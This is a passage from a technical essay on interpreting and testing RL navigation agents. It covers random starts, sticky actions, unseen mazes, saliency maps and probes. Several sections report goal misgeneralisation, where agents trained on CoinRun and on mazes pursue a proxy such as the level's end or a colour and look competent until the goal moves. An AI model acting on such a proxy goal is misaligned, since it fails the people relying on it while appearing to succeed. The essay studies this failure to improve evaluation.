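Every maze had different walls and the agent had no memory, so it must have used the image to find open paths. Its success in new mazes is good evidence that it could see walls and corridors, but no evidence that it could see cheese.

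In *Mechanistic Interpretability of Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Trim and Grayston (2024) examined a trained maze agent. When the cheese was removed from one maze, the agent still moved up, towards the corner, with a probability of over 80%. In another maze, it had to choose between moving up and moving left towards the corner, and it chose left with a probability of 96%. It therefore seemed to prefer the corner rather than just upward movement.

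When the cheese was in the bottom left, the saliency map highlighted the area around the agent and a broad region in the top right, with only a faint response at the cheese. The agent had a 69% probability of moving right. In the early layers that Trim and Grayston inspected, no feature map responded specifically to the cheese. They suggest that the network had learned to ignore it because its position hardly varied, but also note that those layers may have lacked the resolution to pick it out.

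These examples fit the behaviour that Koch and colleagues observed, but each comes from a single maze. For one further map, they also describe the saliency near the cheese as high in one sentence and minimal in another. Strong saliency in the top right does not prove that the agent has stored a goal location, because the walls there help determine which path leads to the corner.

Koch and colleagues proposed a way to distinguish an agent that heads for the wrong place from one that has memorised a route. They constructed example paths on a 20 × 20 grid. Some went directly to the goal, some directly to the goal's old position, and some wandered at random until they met a memorised path and then followed it. For each set, they calculated the probability that the agent was pursuing a goal rather than reacting in a fixed way to whatever was in front of it. This probability was 0.9999 for the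 first two sets and 0.07 for the third. The paths were generated by simple rules rather than by trained agents, so the results test the measure but do not show how often either error occurs.

Training on varied layouts can give an agent robust skills but the wrong goal. Koch and colleagues list varied training as a precondition for this failure, called goal misgeneralisation, because without it an agent tends to memorise action sequences and then fail altogether in a new setting. A wrong goal is harder to detect than memorisation, because the agent looks competent until the goal moves.

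### How much the coin has to move

A small amount of variation in the right factor can have a large effect. Koch and colleagues trained further agents with the coin placed at random in 2%, 3%, 6% or 11% of levels. As this share rose, the agents less often ran to the end without the coin. A reader of the project's online write-up noted from its chart that moving 2% of the coins had cut such failures to about a third. An agent that always ran to the end would have lost at most 2% of its reward in that training, so this slight penalty was enough to change what most agents did. The same reader noticed that more agents died or got stuck, which the write-up did not explain.

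Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization*, varied how far the coin could move instead of how often. In each condition, they placed coins at random between some point in the level and its right-hand end. They trained ten agents per condition and tested them over 1,000 episodes. Agents trained with the coin always at the end did badly when it was elsewhere. Agents trained with coins spread over the rightmost 20% of the level collected coins anywhere in the test levels, including the 80% where none had appeared during training.

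They also tested the original agents with an invisible coin and found nearly the same rewards as with a visible one, which confirms that those agents collected coins by accident. This control is more direct than a comparison with a crude policy because it removes only the coin from the image.

These agents had recurrent memory and a different training method from Koch and colleagues' agents, so the original failure does not depend on one design. The success of the varied training is strong evidence about the agents' behaviour, since an agent that only ran right would have missed many of the coins. It does not show which features the agents used, because Shah and colleagues did not look inside the networks.

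### Claims about the factor that varied

The experiments suggest that training on varied layouts justifies claims only about the factors that varied. Let z be some factor, such as the coin's distance from the end wall, that has the same value z₀ throughout training. Policies that act alike whenever z = z₀ earn the same reward, even over a million layouts, just as they would in a fixed maze. Their rewards differ once z varies and the reward depends on how the agent responds to it.

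In ordinary CoinRun, the positions of buzzsaws and enemies vary, and an agent that ignores them does badly. So the agent's success in new levels supports the claim that it detects buzzsaws in many places, and the 2020 team's edits add direct evidence. The coin's position relative to the end of the level does not vary, so the same success does not support a claim about coins. Training on varied levels is therefore not enough to make all of an agent's features trustworthy, and each has to be judged separately.

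Training can vary an object's position and still leave its colour and shape fixed. Koch and colleagues trained a maze agent to find a yellow gem placed at random, then gave it a choice between a yellow star and a red gem. It almost always went to the star. Its features for the gem had to work anywhere in the maze, but the goal in training was always both yellow and gem-shaped, so the agent could earn the same reward by following either colour or shape.

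The factor that stays the same during training can even be a proportion or a length of time. In another of their games, the agent earned reward for opening chests with keys, and there were twice as many chests as keys. When they reversed the ratio, the agent went out of its way to collect keys it could not use. Shah and colleagues trained agents to gather apples in a grid while monsters chased them, with shields for protection. Agents trained in 25-step episodes, in which monsters were almost always present, kept collecting too many shields in longer episodes after the monsters had gone. Agents trained in 100-step episodes had experienced the later, safer stage and behaved almost exactly like those trained in the full 200-step episodes.

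The main practical difficulty, as Shah and colleagues point out, is that designers have to anticipate every kind of variety that will matter. A designer who thinks of moving the coin can do so easily, but every environment has many constant features, and most will never seem worth changing.

When two explanations fit the training equally well, other influences decide which one the agent learns. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) tested agents from more than 100 training sequences of one or more tasks in over 250 environments unlike those in training. They found that salient features of the environment drove how the agents generalised, and that goals learned early could persist and influence later ones. If this carries over to CoinRun, an agent that first learned to run right might keep some of that habit even after its designers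 began moving the coin. The order of the layouts would then matter as well as their variety.

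## Does randomising the start force an agent to look?

Varying only where an episode begins changes an experiment much less than generating thousands of layouts does. Psychologists were already varying rats' starting positions in the 1940s to find out what the animals had learned about a maze.

### Releasing a rat from the opposite arm

Suppose a rat always starts in the south arm of a cross-shaped maze and finds food in the west arm. It could have learned to turn left at the junction (response learning) or to go to where the food is (place learning), since both produce the same path. If the experimenter then releases the rat from the north arm, it goes east if it learned to turn left and west if it learned the place.

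Edward Tolman's laboratory introduced the maze in *Studies in spatial learning. II. Place learning versus response learning* (1946), but used it differently. According to Goodman's *Place vs. Response Learning* (2021), Tolman and colleagues trained rats from both arms throughout. In one task the food stayed in one place, and in the other the same turn always led to it. The rats learned the first much faster. In 1948, Blodgett and McCutchan trained rats from a single start and then moved the only landmark, a reflective disc, to the other side of the room. Most of the rats still made their usual turn. Later researchers left the room as it was and moved the rat's starting point. They also put several objects around the maze because, as Goodman points out, a rat with only one landmark may just learn to run towards it.

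Packard and McGaugh (1996), in *Inactivation of Hippocampus or Caudate-Nucleus with Lidocaine*, trained rats from one start box and tested them from the opposite one on days 8 and 16. Control rats went to the food's location on day 8 but repeated the turn they had learned on day 16. Other rats received an anaesthetic in the caudate nucleus, a brain region involved in habits, just before each test. They went to the food's location on both days. The rats therefore still knew where the food was after their behaviour stopped depending on that knowledge.

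This shift does not always occur. In *Knockdown of zif268 in the Posterior Dorsolateral Striatum*, the two strategies were equally common among 12 rats at both tests, although eight rats switched between them. An agent's strategy might also change during training, so a test result from one stage may not hold at a later one.

### Waiting for a random number of moves

In Atari games, the usual way to vary the start is to begin with a random number of no-ops, moves in which the agent does nothing. *The Formalism-Implementation Gap in Reinforcement Learning Research* (Castro, 2025) traces this to the researchers who introduced DQN. They used up to 30 no-ops to avoid overfitting.

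Starting each episode with a random number of no-ops defeats a single list of actions timed from the first frame, as long as the game changes while the agent waits. The no-ops make no difference in Freeway, as Machado and colleagues note, or in Ms. Pac-Man, where the controls have no effect at first. After the wait, the game is as deterministic as before.

A short calculation shows how little the agent then needs to see. Thirty equally likely starts leave an uncertainty of

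log₂ 30 = 4.91 bits.

If an episode may also begin with no wait, there are 31 starts and the figure is 4.95 bits. A single 84 × 84 greyscale frame is 56,448 bits. An agent with memory could identify the start from the first few images, choose the action sequence stored for that start and ignore every later image. For the rest of the episode, I(A; O | T, K) = 0, where K is the number of no-ops.

A feed-forward network has no memory in which to keep K, so for such a network no-ops only add some variety to the images.

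### Starting from a person's game

Nair and colleagues introduced a stricter test. For each of 49 games, they took 100 starting positions from a professional player's sessions and counted only the points the agent scored from there. These starts put the agent in situations it might never have reached by itself. Identifying one of 100 known starts takes only 6.64 bits, so a learner that trained on them could still store a sequence of actions for each. They prevented this by using the human starts only for testing.

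The table compares DQN's average scores with those of a person and of random play.

| Game | DQN, no-op starts | DQN, human starts | Random play, human starts | Person, no-op starts | Person, human starts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asterix | 6,012 | 125 | 165 | 8,503 | 7,536 |
| Wizard of Wor | 3,393 | 246 | 804 | 4,757 | 4,556 |
| Space Invaders | 1,976 | 1,450 | 183 | 1,652 | 1,465 |
| Breakout | 401 | 304 | 1.6 | 31.8 | 27.9 |

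From human starts, DQN scored below random play in seven of the 49 games, including Asterix and Wizard of Wor. It had beaten random play in all seven from no-op starts. Scores from the two kinds of start are not strictly comparable, because the time limits differed and a late start can leave fewer points to win. Machado and colleagues point out that an agent starting much later in a game of Pong cannot win the full 21 points. The comparison with random play avoids this problem because DQN and the random player started from the same positions.

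DQN cannot count steps, so these failures suggest that in some games its responses to images did not generalise to unfamiliar situations. An agent can therefore do well after random no-ops without having learned a general visual policy.

### Random starting places in a maze

In a maze, the experimenter can place the agent on a random square, often called a random spawn point, facing a random direction. A clock policy usually fails under these conditions. If the agent in the cross-shaped maze may start in either the south or the north arm, it has to turn left in one case and right in the other at the same step, so it can't choose the correct turn from the step number alone.

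An image-lookup policy can still succeed, because the right action at each place doesn't depend on where the episode began. It needs a stored action for every distinguishable view in the maze. With 50 squares and eight headings, there are at most 400 such views. That is few for a network like DQN's, which has about 1.5 million parameters (van Hasselt, Guez and Silver, 2015, *Deep Reinforcement Learning with Double Q-learning*). The memoryless agent of Mirowski and colleagues, which played fairly well in a small fixed maze despite random starts, could have learned such a policy.

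A recurrent agent may not even need to keep looking. The ten-cell loop, where the route goes three moves right, two up, three left and two down, shows how quickly the image loses its value. Suppose that the agent starts in a random cell and remembers its past actions. The image then adds the following information about the next action:

| Moves already made | Information from the image |
|---|---|
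| 0 | 1.97 bits |
| 1 | 0.95 bits |
| 2 | 0.40 bits |
| 3 or more | 0 bits |

The total is 3.32 bits, which is log₂ 10, the uncertainty about the starting cell. This is an instance of a general limit. With deterministic dynamics and a settled policy, the start state S₀ determines every later action, so

H(A₀) + H(A₁ | A₀) + H(A₂ | A₀, A₁) + … ≤ H(S₀).

Over a whole episode, the agent never needs more information from the images than it takes to identify its starting position, which is 8.64 bits for 400 equally likely starts. A random start can therefore force a recurrent agent to look when an episode begins, but not to keep looking once it has worked out where it is.

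Random starts don't always achieve even this. In the five-move grid, the route from A1 was up, right, right, up, right. An agent that repeats this sequence without looking reaches the goal within five moves from every square in the corridor, because moving into a wall leaves it where it is. From C2, for instance, it goes up and then right to the goal. With all five squares equally likely and γ = 0.99, the clock policy earns 9.72 on average and the image policy 9.80. Before relying on random starts as a control, an experimenter should find out how well the best fixed sequence of actions does.

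Randomising only the start leaves the goal and walls fixed, so *A Critical Investigation of Deep Reinforcement Learning for Navigation* randomised the start, the goal and the maze in turn.

### Randomising only at test

Random starts at test reveal something about what an agent has already learned, but using them in training changes what it learns. In the five-move grid, an agent trained only from A1 visits five of the 25 combinations of step number and view, which leaves about 1.1 trillion policies that earn full reward. If it trains from every square, it also meets later views at earlier steps, such as the blue painting at step 0. It then visits 15 combinations, which leaves about 1 million policies (4¹⁰) that earn full reward.

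If the agent trained only from A1 and is then tested from the other starts, training never rewarded it for the right action in the ten additional combinations. Success from the new starts suggests that the agent learned more than a timed sequence, provided that no such sequence would work from them. Failure is harder to interpret, because the agent may have been counting steps or using images that it never sees from the new start.

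An agent's success at test is less surprising if it trained with random starts. That success rules out a simple clock policy for that agent, but it isn't evidence about another agent that trained from a fixed start. Good results from the randomly started agent therefore don't support a saliency map of the fixed-start agent.

Varying the start at test also makes an average score meaningful. Nagarajan, Warnell and Stone (2018) point out in *Deterministic Implementations for Reproducibility in Deep Reinforcement Learning* that if an agent always takes its highest-rated action in a deterministic game, 100 episodes from the same start will be identical. They therefore tested their Breakout agents from 100 different starts, each reached by playing a preset sequence of dozens of actions, and made sure that none left the agent in a hopeless position.

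### Random frame skips

Other methods leave the start unchanged and introduce chance throughout the episode. Atari agents usually choose an action only every few frames, and the game repeats that action in between. Random frame skips vary the number of repeats. If each action lasts two, three or four frames with equal probability, the total length of 20 actions has a standard deviation of 3.65 frames, so a stored sequence that depends on precise timing will soon fail.

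But the order of the actions never changes, so a sequence can still work if small differences in timing do no harm, as when the agent runs along a corridor until a wall stops it. Machado and colleagues also objected that an agent cannot respond to anything that happens during an action, and that each new action still takes effect immediately.

### Sticky actions

Machado and colleagues proposed sticky actions instead. At every step, with probability ς, the environment repeats the last action it carried out. Otherwise it carries out the agent's new choice. They set ς to 0.25, so a new action is delayed by k steps with probability 0.75 × 0.25ᵏ, and by a third of a step on average.

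The agent can choose a different action during a delay. This matters in Q\*bert, where the player hops around a pyramid and loses a life by jumping off. An agent about to land near the edge can choose to do nothing, and the earlier jump will probably not continue long enough to carry it over. With a fixed delay it could not cancel the jump, and with uniformly random actions a single random move could send it over the edge.

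Repeating an action makes no difference if the agent wanted the same action again, so a stored sequence is at risk only when the action changes. If it has 20 changes and the environment makes an independent draw at each, the chance that the whole sequence runs unaltered is

0.75²⁰ = 0.0032, or about 0.3%.

Each draw also adds 0.81 bits of uncertainty about what the environment did, so 20 draws add about 16 bits. Unlike the uncertainty about a random start, this uncertainty grows throughout the episode. An agent that knows only which actions it chose can no longer work out its exact position, but one that also receives its velocity may be able to, because it can detect when a move has failed.

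Even when sticky actions alter its planned sequence, a blind policy could do quite well in some mazes by spending extra steps on each leg. Suppose every leg of a route ends at a wall and the agent holds each action for two steps longer than necessary. It then misses a turn only if the environment repeats the old action three times in a row, which has a probability of 1 in 64. The chance of completing 20 turns is (63/64)²⁰, or 73%.

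An image-lookup policy handles sticky actions even more easily. In the five-move grid, if a sticky action repeats "up" at the lamp when the policy chose "right", the agent stays where it is, sees the lamp again and chooses "right" again. During the first five steps, sticky actions also bring the agent to earlier views at later steps, such as the lamp at step 3, which adds the ten combinations of view and step that random starts left out. With random starts and sticky actions together, training can visit all 25 combinations, and only the image policy earns full reward. But this policy needs only the original five stored pairs of view and action, and there is no reason to expect it to work in a different maze.

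### What sticky actions did to three learners

Machado and colleagues tested sticky actions by repeating their comparison of the Brute, which memorises action sequences, with two methods that learn from the screen. The table gives the scores with sticky actions and, in brackets, those scores as percentages of each method's deterministic score.

| Game | The Brute | Sarsa | DQN |
|---|---|---|---|
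| Asterix | 308 (4%) | 3,411 (82%) | 3,123 (89%) |
| Beam Rider | 428 (38%) | 1,851 (88%) | 4,552 (97%) |
| Freeway | 0.0 (0%) | 31.8 (99%) | 31.6 (98%) |
| Seaquest | 81 (13%) | 1,204 (90%) | 1,431 (102%) |
| Space Invaders | 148 (10%) | 583 (81%) | 687 (102%) |

The Brute lost most of its score in every game. Random play in the study by Nair and colleagues averaged 148 in Space Invaders, 68 in Seaquest and 210 in Asterix from no-op starts, so the Brute scored little more than a random player would. The two studies used different rules, so this comparison is rough. Machado and colleagues concluded that only the Brute's scores fell substantially, although Sarsa also lost almost a fifth of its score in two games.

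This is good evidence that sticky actions can reveal when a learner depends on exact sequences. DQN's small drops in score are weaker evidence about what it sees, because a lookup policy and a general one could both still perform well despite an occasional repeated action.

The experiment also doesn't compare sticky actions with the other controls. Machado and colleagues state that methods like the Brute still perform well with no-op and human starts, which follows from the remaining determinism, but they compare scores only with and without sticky actions.

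### Practice in 2025 and 2026

Sticky actions have become common in Atari research, but Castro reports that most implementations still default to a maximum of 30 no-ops. He also found that popular software libraries differ in other settings that affect where episodes begin, such as whether losing a life ends an episode. Agents in two papers can therefore train on the same game from different sets of starts.

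Recent work on agents' performance often uses sticky actions. *Mastering Atari 2600 Games with Discovered Options* (2026) used them for ten games that are hard to explore, and *OPTS-TTPO* (2026) used them for 57 games. *OPTS-TTPO* cautions that its comparison does not isolate the effect of randomness in the environment, since every run used the same sticky-action rule. *STORI* (2025) studies randomness itself, using altered versions of games such as Breakout and Boxing in which researchers can control different kinds of randomness separately.

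The use of sticky actions also varies in studies of what happens inside networks. *Why Units Die in the Layer After a Frozen Random Encoder* (2026) examined agents that played Breakout, Pong and Space Invaders, with a sticky-action probability of 0.25 in some runs and no sticky actions in others. Anyone interpreting one of these agents has to check the settings of its run, because an agent trained without sticky actions may have had much less reason to keep using the screen.

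## What does a test on unseen layouts prove?

Even with random starts and sticky actions, an agent can memorise an action for every view in its one maze. *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (Cobbe, Klimov and colleagues, 2019) cites work by Zhang and colleagues in which neither measure reliably stopped agents from memorising generated grid mazes. Such memories are useless in a held-out layout, which the experimenter uses only for testing. What else the test can show depends on how well a blind agent would score there and on what the new layout changes besides the walls.

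### Five stages from fixed to random

In *A Critical Investigation of Deep Reinforcement Learning for Navigation*, Dhiman, Banerjee and colleagues tested a simplified version of the maze agent built by Mirowski and colleagues. At each step, a recurrent network received a first-person image and the agent's previous action and reward. The network also learned to predict depth and to recognise places the agent had already visited, which sped up training. The agent earned 10 points for reaching the goal and 1 for each apple on the way, and a small penalty discouraged it from moving along the walls. Each time it reached the goal, it reappeared in the same maze, until 1,200 steps had passed.

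A program generated 1,100 mazes. The researchers used 1,000 for training and set aside the other 100 for testing. They also used ten of the training mazes for experiments that each involved a single maze.

They wanted to know whether the agent learned where the goal was during an episode and then used that knowledge, so they measured two things besides reward. One compares the time taken to find the goal at first with the average time taken later. If the agent reaches the goal n times, first at step τ₁ and last at step τₙ, the latency ratio is

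(n − 1)τ₁ / (τₙ − τ₁).

For example, an agent that arrives at steps 300, 400, 500 and 600 took 300 steps the first time and 100 on average afterwards, so its ratio is 3. An agent that searches from scratch every time should have a ratio of about 1.

The other measure, distance inefficiency, divides the distance the agent travels after first finding the goal by the approximate length of the shortest routes. A perfect score is 1. If three later journeys have shortest routes of 4, 6 and 10 squares and the agent travels 5, 9 and 16, the score is 30/20 = 1.5.

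The researchers then varied the start, the goal and the maze in five stages. When the goal was random, its position changed between episodes but not within them.

| Stage | Start | Goal | Maze | Latency ratio | Distance inefficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Fixed | Fixed | One | About 1 expected | Close to 1 |
| 2 | Random | Fixed | One | About 1 expected | Close to 1 |
| 3 | Fixed | Random | One | Above 1 on average | Above 1 |
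| 4 | Random | Random | One | Above 1 | Above 1 |
| 5 | Random | Random | 1,000 | Close to 1 | Large |

In the first two stages of this table, the latency ratio is 1 because the agent learned the goal's location in training and can go straight there, so it has nothing left to learn. In stage 5, the ratio is 1 because the agent has to search, and its later searches are no faster than its first. In stages 3 and 4, the agent made use of having found the goal but still took longer routes than necessary.

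Dhiman and colleagues concluded that the agent could use what it learned about a maze only if it had trained on that maze. Stage 5 complicates this conclusion, because its ten test mazes were among the 1,000 training mazes, yet the agent no longer improved within an episode. The difference between stages 4 and 5 therefore comes from the number of training mazes, not from unfamiliarity. Perhaps the agent had too little practice in each maze to memorise it, and had learned no general way to remember a new one.

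In a separate experiment on the 100 unseen mazes, average reward rose when the number of training mazes increased from 10 to 100, but did not rise significantly further at 500 or 1,000. Neither measure indicated that the agent was using what it had found out about the maze. The researchers suggested that it had learned an average way of exploring, and that 100 training mazes were enough to learn it.

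### Two simple mazes

To see what this exploration looked like, they put the agent trained on 1,000 mazes into two very simple mazes, each with only two paths to the goal. In the square maze, it took the shorter path in 50.4% of 100 episodes (± 12.8 percentage points) and tended to set off in whichever direction it was facing. The other maze had a junction where the choice did not depend on the agent's initial direction, and there it took the shorter path 42.6% of the time (± 35.1 points). Neither result differs clearly from guessing, although the second is too uncertain to support much of a conclusion.

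These results are evidence against the agent remembering a map, but it could still see the walls. An agent that saw every wall clearly but forgot where the goal was would also choose the shorter path about half the time.

### The same heat map after 1 maze and after 1,000

Dhiman and colleagues also made gradient maps for two agents, one trained on a single maze and the other on 1,000. They added up the absolute gradients of the training loss for each pixel and rescaled every image so its largest value was 1. For most of the episode, both maps narrowed to a few pixels in a thin band across the centre of the image. The researchers suggested that this band contained the information needed for navigation.

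The two agents were trained very differently, and the stage results show that this affected their behaviour, but the heat maps did not show the difference. In the map from the agent trained on one maze, the same pixels would be bright whether the agent had learned to look down corridors for openings or recognised a familiar corridor and recalled the next turn. Someone who saw only that map might have concluded that it had learned to look for openings.

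The central band may result more from the camera's view than from training. In a first-person view of a maze, the floor and ceiling look similar everywhere and fill much of the bottom and top of the image, while the far end of a corridor appears near the middle. Any network that responds to differences between views might therefore produce a bright band there. A map from an untrained network would have helped to check this.

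Rescaling every image also hid the overall strength of each network's response, which might have distinguished the agents. The maps used the gradient of the loss, which in such an agent can include the value estimate and the side tasks as well as the choice of action, so a bright pixel may not have affected where the agent went.

The researchers made the map for the agent trained on 1,000 mazes while it was in one of its training mazes. They therefore compared narrow with broad training, but not familiar with unfamiliar layouts. The comparison shows that a plausible-looking map can fail to distinguish agents with very different experience, but two example sequences are too few to show that such maps are always alike.

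### Success rates as the number of layouts grows

Cobbe and colleagues measured how many layouts an agent must train on before it does as well on new ones. They trained agents on different numbers of levels and tested each agent, with no further training, on levels from the same generator. In RandomMazes, a recurrent agent saw the 9 × 9 area of squares around it and had 500 steps to find the goal in mazes 3 to 25 squares wide. The table gives success rates in that game and in CoinRun, where the agent had a similar network without memory.

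| Training levels | Mazes, training | Mazes, new | CoinRun, training | CoinRun, new |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 92.1% | 68.1% | 97.7% | 84.8% |
| 4,000 | 92.9% | 77.8% | 97.7% | 95.9% |
| 16,000 | 99.2% | 87.5% | 98.0% | 97.8% |
| 64,000 | 98.6% | 97.7% | not tested | not tested |
| Unlimited | 98.8% | 99.4% | 98.1% | 98.3% |

With 1,000 training mazes, the number used in the navigation study, the gap was still 24 percentage points. It took 64,000 mazes to reduce it to one point. An agent trained on 1,000 layouts can therefore still rely partly on memory of them. The two studies are not directly comparable, because a RandomMazes episode ends at the goal, so the agent has no chance to return there faster.

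The gap between training and test scores can also be misleading. A smaller network trained on 16,000 CoinRun levels had a gap of 1.7 points, while a larger network trained on 2,000 levels had a gap of 6.9. Yet the larger network completed more of the new levels, 90.9% compared with 87.6%. The smaller network's gap was narrow partly because it did worse on the levels it had practised.

Success rates also need comparing with chance. Keshari (2026), in *What Does a ProcGen Generalization Gap Measure?*, compared trained agents with a player choosing random actions on the same levels. The agents had trained on 200 levels of each of eight games with a small computing budget. In Heist, a maze game with locked doors, they averaged 2.88 on new levels, while the random player averaged 3.15. Longer training raised the agents' score on the training levels to 6.94, where random play scored 3.54, but did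 not improve their score on new levels.

The result can also depend on how the agent chooses actions from its probabilities. In another of the games, Miner, agents that sampled actions from their probabilities scored 5.93 on new levels, about five times the random player's 1.17. When the same networks always took their most probable action, they scored 0.60, about half as much as random play. Keshari suggests that an agent with fixed choices can keep repeating a failing path that random moves would eventually escape. Someone who saw only the second score might conclude that the agents had learned nothing that carried over to new levels.

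### Unseen mazes in 2025 and 2026

Unlike the navigation agent, more recent agents have succeeded in unseen mazes. Li and Liu (2025), in *Embodied World Models Emerge from Navigational Task in Open-Ended Environments*, trained recurrent agents in a stream of new 10 × 10 mazes. An agent sensed only the 3 × 3 squares around it, and each time it reached the goal, it went back to the start with its memory intact. In 10,000 unseen mazes, it reached the goal 96% of the time, and its last path was close to the shortest, with a path optimality of 0.92.

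Li and Liu's result refutes any general claim that trained networks can't use what they learn about a new maze. It does not show that the navigation agent would have succeeded with more training, because Li and Liu used symbols instead of images and selected networks by the length of their final path, which directly rewarded using what they had learned.

The study also kept a form of fixed start, because the agent always returned to the same place within each maze and could shorten its path by remembering a sequence of turns. Li and Liu acknowledge that short paths and high success rates do not show whether the agent encodes direction and distance or relies on memorised patterns. They found ring-shaped patterns in the network's memory, but they recorded these while the agent repeated the same circuit, and a simple count of steps around a loop would also produce a ring. Their better evidence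 is that copying the memory from an agent's best run into the network cut the typical time to settle on a good route from about 250 steps to 50. The memory evidently held what the agent needed, though this could have been either a map or a list of turns.

Some methods still have difficulty learning from earlier attempts. *METTA* (2026) compared three methods that let an agent carry information between episodes in a maze. The agent often retraced its paths with the two older methods, but with the new one it searched more widely in the first episode and headed more directly for the goal later. This comparison is based on example paths. Researchers also still use fixed layouts. *JAXenstein* (2026), a benchmark for agents with a first-person view, includes three maze maps from the software that Mirowski and colleagues used, each with a fixed or a random goal.

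Jestel, Bach and colleagues (2026) examined how different an unseen layout has to be from the training layouts. In *Beyond Specialization*, they trained simulated robots on maps from four generators and tested them on 1,000 new maps from each. The robots sensed obstacles with a laser rangefinder rather than a camera, and were given the direction and distance of the goal. The table gives success rates for three of the training conditions.

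| Training maps | Scattered obstacles | Mazes | Irregular passages | Tile-based maps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scattered obstacles | 99.5% | 3.3% | 49.6% | 50.5% |
| Mazes | 84.6% | 75.1% | 65.5% | 41.9% |
| All four | 99.1% | 76.7% | 97.0% | 93.2% |

The robot trained among scattered obstacles was almost perfect on new maps of the same kind, but it crashed 96.7% of the time in mazes. An unseen map from the same generator is therefore a much weaker test than one from a different generator.

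### What success rules out

If an agent succeeds in many unseen layouts, it is not replaying a memorised route, provided that no single sequence of moves works in most of them. It is also unlikely to be matching images to memorised actions, unless the new mazes repeat views that called for the same actions in training. It could still be relying on a habit that works in all the mazes, whether or not that habit involves sight.

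Wall-following is one such habit. In a maze without loops, an agent that keeps one hand on the wall eventually passes through every corridor. Such a maze with n squares has n − 1 connections between neighbouring squares, and the agent crosses each of them twice before returning to the start. It therefore finds the goal by touch alone within 2(n − 1) moves, or 48 in a 5 × 5 maze.

The blind agents of Wijmans and colleagues spent most of each episode close to a wall, which shows that training can produce this habit. Their success rate in new buildings was 95.1%, about the same as the 94.0% of an agent with a depth camera, which another team had trained on more buildings. Success rates alone were therefore not enough to tell which agent was blind, but the blind agents scored only 62.9 on a measure that combines success with the directness of the path, while the sighted one scored 83.0.

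Beating random play is therefore not enough to show that an agent uses what it sees. A better comparison is with a blind agent that has the same memory, training and non-visual inputs. If the two do equally well, the test gives no reason to believe that images helped. If the sighted agent does better, images probably helped somewhere, but the comparison does not show which part of them mattered. Success on new layouts also does not support a claim about a cue that never moved relative to the reward, such as the coin at the end of every CoinRun level.

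### What failure leaves open

An agent can depend entirely on its images and still fail in a new maze. The clearest example is an image-lookup agent, which has no action stored for an unfamiliar view. Wijmans and colleagues trained blind agents in a single building, and their success rate fell from 100% there to 0% elsewhere. An image-lookup agent might well do the same, so such a drop shows that the agent learned something specific to the building but doesn't show whether it used images.

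The robot that crashed in Jestel and colleagues' study probably did use its sensor in training, because the obstacles were in different places on every map and it could not have memorised where they were. It seems to have learned to respond to them in a way that worked in open spaces but failed in corridors.

Unfamiliar textures are another possible cause. *Scalable Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning for Generalizable Spatial Intelligence in Visuomotor Agents* (2025) describes an agent trained in the video game Minecraft and then transferred to other virtual worlds and a wheeled robot. The robot sometimes hit obstacles and often failed to reach more distant targets, which the paper attributes to differences in visual texture. This is plausible, but moving from a game to a real robot also changes the camera, the motion and the layout of the surroundings, so the failures do not show how much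 texture mattered.

An agent may also see well but search badly. Jestel and colleagues' maze-trained robot crashed in only 2.8% of new mazes but ran out of time in 22.1%. *Blindfolded Experts Generalize Better* (2025) trained networks to imitate people playing 200 levels of a maze game. Networks trained on ordinary demonstrations overfitted, and their scores on new levels fell slightly as training went on. Scores kept improving when the demonstrators were "blindfolded" experts, who lacked some of the information about the task. One likely reason is that a person who can see the whole solution goes straight to it and never demonstrates how to search.

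### Changing the walls and the textures separately

A new layout usually changes what the walls look like as well as where they are. In the ProcGen games that Keshari used, a single seed determines each level's layout, textures and object positions, so the gap in performance between training and new levels mixes the effects of all three. An experimenter can separate them by using one seed for the geometry and another for the appearance.

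To change only the geometry, the experimenter generates new walls with the same program and covers them with the training textures in the same proportions. Corridor widths, lighting and the camera stay the same. It also helps to check that dead ends, corners and junctions are about as common as before, since otherwise the new mazes may be harder. If one texture always marked the goal in training, the experimenter has to decide whether to keep it there, because moving it tests a different claim.

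An experimenter can change only the maze's appearance by replacing the surfaces and keeping the walls, start, goal and objects in place. Shuffling the familiar textures among the walls tests whether the agent relied on a particular texture in a particular place, while using new textures tests whether it can cope with surfaces it has never seen. An agent might pass one test and fail the other.

Several studies have varied appearance in this way. Chaplot and colleagues, whose work Dhiman and colleagues discuss, tested agents on new textures but kept the geometry the same. *From Memories to Maps* (2025) kept the connections in a 5 × 5 grid fixed but gave its squares new sensory codes and moved the reward. Brown and Young reserved one colour and two shapes for testing, so they could change an object's appearance without changing how they generated the mazes. *Wan-R1* (2026) studies a model that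 solves mazes by generating video, and reports separate results for harder mazes, new textures and new types of maze. On 3D mazes with new textures, its model got 79.2% exactly right, against at most 50.0% for a baseline trained only on worked examples.

The navigation agent had trained with randomly textured walls, and removing either the random textures or the apples made no significant difference in unseen mazes. Unfamiliar textures therefore probably do not explain why it failed to use what it found, although its scores varied so much that a moderate effect could have gone unnoticed.

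The table shows how different policies should respond to each change if they start from the usual place, assuming that the agent relies on only one strategy.

| Policy | New geometry, familiar textures | Same geometry, new textures |
|---|---|---|
| Clock policy | Fails | Succeeds |
| Image lookup based on textures | Fails | Fails |
| Wall-following by touch | Succeeds | Succeeds |
| Visual policy tied to familiar textures | Succeeds | Fails |
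| Visual policy based on the shape of openings | Succeeds | Succeeds |

The two tests together distinguish more policies than either does alone, but wall-following by touch and a visual policy based on shape still give the same results on both.

Testing new textures and new geometry together is worthwhile because their effects may not be additive. Suppose an agent succeeds in 95% of episodes in its training mazes, 90% with new textures, 60% with new geometry and 30% with both. The new textures reduce success by 5 percentage points in familiar mazes but by 30 in unfamiliar ones. An agent that can follow a memorised route may be little affected by new textures, so testing them only in training mazes could greatly understate how much the agent relies on textures when it has to find its way.

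### Separate results for saliency maps and probes

The same reasoning applies to measurements inside the network. Suppose that a probe identifies the type of junction ahead correctly 90% of the time in training mazes and 20% of the time in unseen ones. If 900 of the 1,000 test episodes come from training mazes, the pooled accuracy is

0.9 × 90% + 0.1 × 20% = 83%.

This figure would suggest that the agent's code for junctions carries over fairly well to unseen mazes, even though the probe has mostly learned to recognise familiar places. The experimenter should fit the probe on training mazes only, then report its accuracy and the agent's success rate separately for each kind of maze. Without the success rate, a reader can't tell whether low accuracy in unseen mazes comes from an agent that navigates well by some other means or from one that is lost.

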